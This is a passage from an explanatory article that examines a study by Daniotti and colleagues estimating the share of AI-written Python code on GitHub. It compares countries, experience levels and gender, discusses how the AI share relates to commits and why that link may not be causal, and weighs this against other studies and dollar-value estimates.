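All the 2026 figures describe a later period than the 29%. At the end of 2024, most developers still used AI through chatbots and autocomplete, and agents that could finish a long task alone were rare. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the American share had risen from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024. With growth that fast, a 75% share at one company in 2026 is compatible with a national share of 20%, 29% or 35% two years earlier. To confirm or refute the estimate, researchers would need another measure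 of new Python functions from the same period, based on records of who wrote them rather than on how the code looks.

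## Differences between countries and levels of experience

At the end of 2024, AI wrote a larger share of Python functions in the United States than in any of the other five countries. China had the lowest share, less than half that of the United States.

| Country | *Science* version | Preprint | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 30.1% | Ahead throughout, with a shrinking lead |
| France | 24% | 23.2% | Early rise, close behind the US |
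| Germany | 23% | 24.3% | Early rise, close behind the US |
| India | 20% | 21.6% | Slow start, rapid rise from 2023 |
| Russia | 15% | 15.4% | Slower rise |
| China | 12% | 11.7% | Slower rise |

The figures in the *Science* column come from the Complexity Science Hub press release. The print summary by Daniotti and colleagues puts France at 23% and Germany at 24%, so one of the two sources has probably swapped them. The discrepancy hardly matters, because samples of 2,000 developers a year are too small to separate countries one point apart. If 1,000 of a country's sampled developers added functions in the last quarter of 2024, and their individual AI shares had a standard deviation of 30 points, the sampling error would be about two points either way, and more if a few prolific people wrote most of the functions. France and Germany are effectively tied, India is probably a little behind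 them, and the gap between the US and China is far too large to be due to chance.

The gaps between countries look smaller when expressed in time. From 2022 to the end of 2024, the share of AI-written functions in the US grew by roughly one percentage point a month. At that pace, the US would have passed India's 20% about nine months before the end of 2024, and China's 12% about seventeen months before it. These timings are rough, because the share actually rose in jumps.

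### Access to AI models

Daniotti et al. suggest that AI use may be lower in China and Russia because providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic block access and because censorship limits local use. Many people get around the blocks with a VPN, a service that makes them appear to be in another country. In the preprint, Daniotti et al. pointed to regulation and sanctions, and thought sanctions might matter more inside companies than for individuals.

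These explanations are plausible, but the study does not test them. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, whom Daniotti et al. cite on VPNs, found higher use of ChatGPT for science in countries that prohibit it. Blocked access also can't explain why France, Germany and India trail the US, since developers there could use the same models as Americans.

Later data give the access explanation some indirect support. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025*, DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, gained the most ground in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. People there seem to have wanted a capable model and adopted one when they could get it. Wachs said in the Complexity Science Hub press release that DeepSeek's breakthrough came after the study's data ended and that China's gap might close quickly.

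None of this confirms the ranking for code. Microsoft's finding on DeepSeek is about general use, not programming. Usage records from OpenAI or Anthropic would be a poor check on the estimates for China and Russia, because a company that blocks a country records few users there, and those who connect through a VPN appear to be in another country.

### Errors that differ between countries

An error could change the ranking of the six countries only if it were larger in some countries than in others.

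Errors in developers' locations may explain some of the measured differences between countries. A GitHub profile gives only a developer's self-reported current location, so someone who moved from Bangalore to Seattle in 2023 may count as American for the whole period. Comparing these locations with internet addresses is a weaker check for China than for other countries, because VPNs disguise addresses there.

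Many Chinese developers also use Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub. Daniotti et al. acknowledge that this may distort their 12% estimate for China, but the direction is unclear. If developers who choose GitHub are more used to foreign services and therefore more likely to use ChatGPT, the estimate is too high for Chinese developers as a whole. It is too low if the projects that use AI most are on Gitee.

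The most serious problem is that the classifier was trained on the output of three OpenAI models. Chinese developers had domestic alternatives in 2024, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's earlier coding models. If the classifier misses more of the code these models write, a difference in which models developers use will appear in the corrected estimates as a difference in how much they use AI.

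Suppose AI wrote 20% of a country's functions, but the classifier caught only 60% of them. It also wrongly flags 8% of the human-written ones. The correction assumes the illustrative rates used earlier, 95% and 8%:

```
detection rate    = 0.60*0.20 + 0.08*0.80 = 0.184
reported AI share = (0.184 - 0.08) / (0.95 - 0.08) = 0.12
```

The study would report 12%, the same as its figure for China, although the real share was 20%. On these numbers, a detection problem could account for almost half of the 17-point gap with the US.

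For missed detections to explain the whole 17-point gap between the US and China, the classifier would have to detect only about 44% of the AI-written functions in China while detecting 95% in the US. That seems unlikely. Some Chinese developers used ChatGPT through a VPN, and some Americans used Claude, which was also missing from the training data. The classifier's accuracy also fell only "somewhat" in tests on newer models, including one from DeepSeek. China probably used less AI than the US at the end of 2024, but the true gap could be well under 17 points.

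### New and experienced developers

In the United States, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code in 2024, and the most experienced developers for 27%. The corresponding figures in the preprint were 41% and 28%. AI use declines gradually with experience. In the preprint's regression table, developers with one to three years of experience do not differ significantly from newcomers, but AI use is about 6 percentage points lower among those with seven years and about 10 points lower among those with thirteen or more.

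This difference between group averages is a poor predictor of an individual's AI use. In the same table, experience accounts for less than 1% of the variation in AI share between developers. Part of that variation is noise, because a share calculated from a few functions is imprecise, but there must be many veterans who use AI heavily and newcomers who hardly use it.

Experience here means years since a developer's first recorded activity on GitHub. A 24-year-old who joined at school therefore counts as more experienced than an engineer who spent twenty years at a bank and opened an account in 2023. The data start in 2011, so the top category also combines people with thirteen years of experience and people with thirty. Such errors usually make differences between groups look smaller, so the gap by true experience may be larger.

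Changes in programming style could make the gap between newcomers and experienced programmers look larger than it is, because people who learned Python recently are more likely to write in a modern style, which the classifier may mistake for AI. If it wrongly flagged 12% of the functions newcomers wrote themselves, instead of 8%, their corrected share of AI-written functions would be 34%, not 37%, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7. Only a much larger error would remove the gap. Daniotti et al. also note that earlier studies found higher AI use among people early in their careers.

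### Women and men

Daniotti et al. found no difference in AI use between women and men, whereas most earlier studies found a difference. GitHub does not record gender, so Daniotti et al. inferred it from first names. According to the preprint, they used a program that looks up each name in a dictionary for the developer's country, and they put uncertain cases in a separate group.

In the preprint, the average AI share was 41.4% for women and 1.5 points lower for men. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points lower to 2 points higher for men, which is consistent with a small gap but not a large one. Wrong guesses about gender would also make the two groups look more alike than they are. The contrast with earlier surveys may come from the sample, since people who publish Python code have already chosen a technical activity, and a gap in the general population could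 partly reflect who makes that choice.

### The average developer and the average function

The preprint's averages of about 41% and its national share of 30.1% were calculated differently. The national share counts every function equally, so prolific developers have more influence on it. For the comparisons by gender and experience, Daniotti and colleagues calculated a share for each developer and then averaged those shares.

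Suppose one developer writes 90 functions, 18 of them with AI, and another writes 10, 8 of them with AI. Their AI shares are 20% and 80%, which average 50%, but AI wrote only 26% of the 100 functions. The average over developers is higher because the person who writes fewer functions uses AI for a larger share of them. The preprint's figures suggest a similar pattern among American developers, so 29% is a poor description of the typical user.

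### Output of the same developer over time

Comparing heavy users of AI with light users would be a poor way to measure its effect on output, since the two groups differ in many other ways. Daniotti et al. therefore compared each American developer with themselves in different quarters. The preprint gives the model, which in simplified form is:

```
log(commits + 1) = b * AI share + developer effect
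                   + quarter effect + error
```

The developer effect accounts for everything about a person that stays the same, such as talent or a habit of making many small commits. The quarter effect accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as a holiday season. With both included, the coefficient `b` measures how commits change when a developer's AI share changes.

Suppose a developer makes 40 commits in a quarter without AI and 44, or 10% more, in a later quarter when AI writes half of their functions. If commits by developers whose AI use didn't change rose by 4% over the same period, the remaining increase of about 6% is associated with the 50% AI share. Proportionally, an AI share of 29% would be associated with an increase of a little over 3%.

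In *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues estimate that moving from no AI to a 29% share is associated with 3.6% more commits, or about two more for someone who makes 50 a quarter. The result was similar for commits that change several files and for commits that add new libraries (packages of ready-made code for tasks such as drawing graphs). In the preprint, they had estimated 2.4% for a 30% share.

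The increase was 6.2% among senior developers, those with at least six years on GitHub, and was not statistically significant among early-career developers. Senior developers who used AI also tried more new combinations of libraries, which Daniotti et al. interpret as a move into unfamiliar kinds of programming. They suggest that experienced people are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

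In Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), Wachs says of junior and senior programmers that "the gap is widening, not closing". This is a strong reading, because the result for early-career developers is not significant and a small benefit to them could easily go undetected. For instance, if the two groups had equal weight in the overall estimate, 3.6% overall and 6.2% for seniors would imply about 1% for early-career developers. Commits also don't capture some of what a beginner might gain from AI, such as finishing a task that would have been too hard without it.

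### Whether AI causes the extra commits

Daniotti and colleagues write in the abstract that output "consequently increased", but their method can't establish that AI was the cause. A developer who starts a new project may write many new functions, ask ChatGPT for help with them and make more commits, all in the same quarter. The commits might have risen just as much without ChatGPT. The developer and quarter effects don't remove this problem, because the new project is specific to one developer at one time. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues say that their design is "not optimized for identifying causal effects".

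Daniotti et al. ran a placebo test on data from before 2022. Hardly anyone used AI coding tools then, so differences in the detected AI share should mostly be false positives and should not predict output. The result for commits was fairly reassuring. A 30% detected share was associated with about 3% fewer commits, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% fewer to 2% more, so false positives don't seem to produce the positive association in the full data.

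The placebo test is less convincing for libraries. In that test, the same detected share was associated with about 2% more library combinations that were new to the developer, compared with 3.5% in the main analysis. The placebo result was not statistically significant, but it is too imprecise to rule out that false flags explain much of the main result. The table for the test lists only quarter effects, so the model apparently compared different developers with each other. No test on data from before 2022 can address the new-project problem, which arises only once people use AI.

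Random measurement error probably makes the estimated effects of AI use on output too small. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues estimated each developer's AI share at a given time from just eight functions. If AI writes a quarter of someone's code, a sample of eight will often contain one or three AI-written functions instead of two, so the measured share will vary between 12.5% and 37.5% with no change in behaviour. Because this variation doesn't affect commits, it weakens the measured relationship between AI use and output. When they averaged over more functions, up to 20, the estimated effects grew. In *Science*, they report that correcting for measurement error increases the estimates substantially.

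More commits do not necessarily mean better software, since fixing a bug that AI introduced also adds a commit. Daniotti et al. leave code quality to future research and suggest measuring how issues get resolved, whether projects accept the code and how much of it has automated tests.

### Estimates from usage records

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal usage records for more than 100,000 developers, so they could identify when a person started using an AI tool without having to infer it from the code. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI privately, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

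Another study found much larger effects than Daniotti et al. did. Autocomplete tools such as the original Copilot raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Only the autocomplete figure can reasonably be compared with Daniotti et al.'s, because their data end before agents spread in 2025.

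The 3.6% and 40% estimates differ partly because they measure the effects of different changes. Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect of adopting a tool, whereas the 3.6% is the estimated effect of a rise in AI share from 0 to 29%. Extended to a share of 100%, the *Science* estimate would be about 13%, still only a third as large as the 40%. Measurement error could explain some of the remaining difference.

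The 40% may also be too high, because developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as a busy period starts. Demirer and colleagues took precautions such as matching on activity over the previous twelve weeks and running placebo tests with non-AI tools, but these can't fully replace random assignment. In field experiments that assigned Copilot at random within companies, commits rose by about 14%. That estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it is compatible with almost no effect and with more than 30%.

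The two studies also seem to differ on who benefits. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, while the study in *Science* found that the benefits went to senior ones. Both findings could be true, since a senior developer may commit less often than a student, but the difference is a reason for caution about the claim that AI mainly helps people who are already productive.

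Demirer and colleagues' results on finished software are more relevant to what a commit is worth. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and commits by 36%, but releases (the numbered versions that developers publish for users) by only 10%. They attribute the smaller increases in commits and releases to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. In four large app marketplaces, they also found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used them.

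### The value in dollars

Daniotti et al. estimate that AI coding tools generate code worth 23 to 38 billion dollars a year in the United States. They calculated this as 3.6% of the wages that American employers pay for programming, which they put at 637 to 1,063 billion dollars a year.

The wage figure is itself an estimate, because many people program for only part of their working day. According to the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues used an LLM, Llama 3.3, to estimate how much programming each task involves, based on official descriptions of the tasks in almost 900 occupations. They then combined the results with data on working time, wages and employment. The totals ranged from 440 to 746 billion dollars, depending on the instructions to the LLM and the wage data. The preprint's final value was 9.6 to 14.4 billion dollars. It has since increased, about equally because of a higher wage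 figure and a larger effect on commits.

The multiplication also requires AI use to be as common in other code as in public Python projects, and the extra commits to be as valuable as the programming that employers already pay for. Daniotti et al. show how much some of these assumptions matter:

| Assumption | Increase in output | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit outside Python | 3.6%, Python only | $4–6 billion |
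| Same benefit in all languages | 3.6% | $23–38 billion |
| Effects from experiments on programmers | 6.0–15.7% | $38–167 billion |

The bottom row uses experiments that measured how quickly programmers finished tasks, which Daniotti et al. consider arguably more relevant than commits. It also does not account for the possibility that cheaper programming lowers the price of code.

All three rows estimate the value of developers' work, not of the software that reaches users. If releases rose by 10% for every 36% increase in commits, as Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete, a 3.6% increase in commits would mean about 1% more releases. Applying that 1% to the same wages would give a value of about 6 to 11 billion dollars a year. Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, since one may contain a minor fix and another a year's work.
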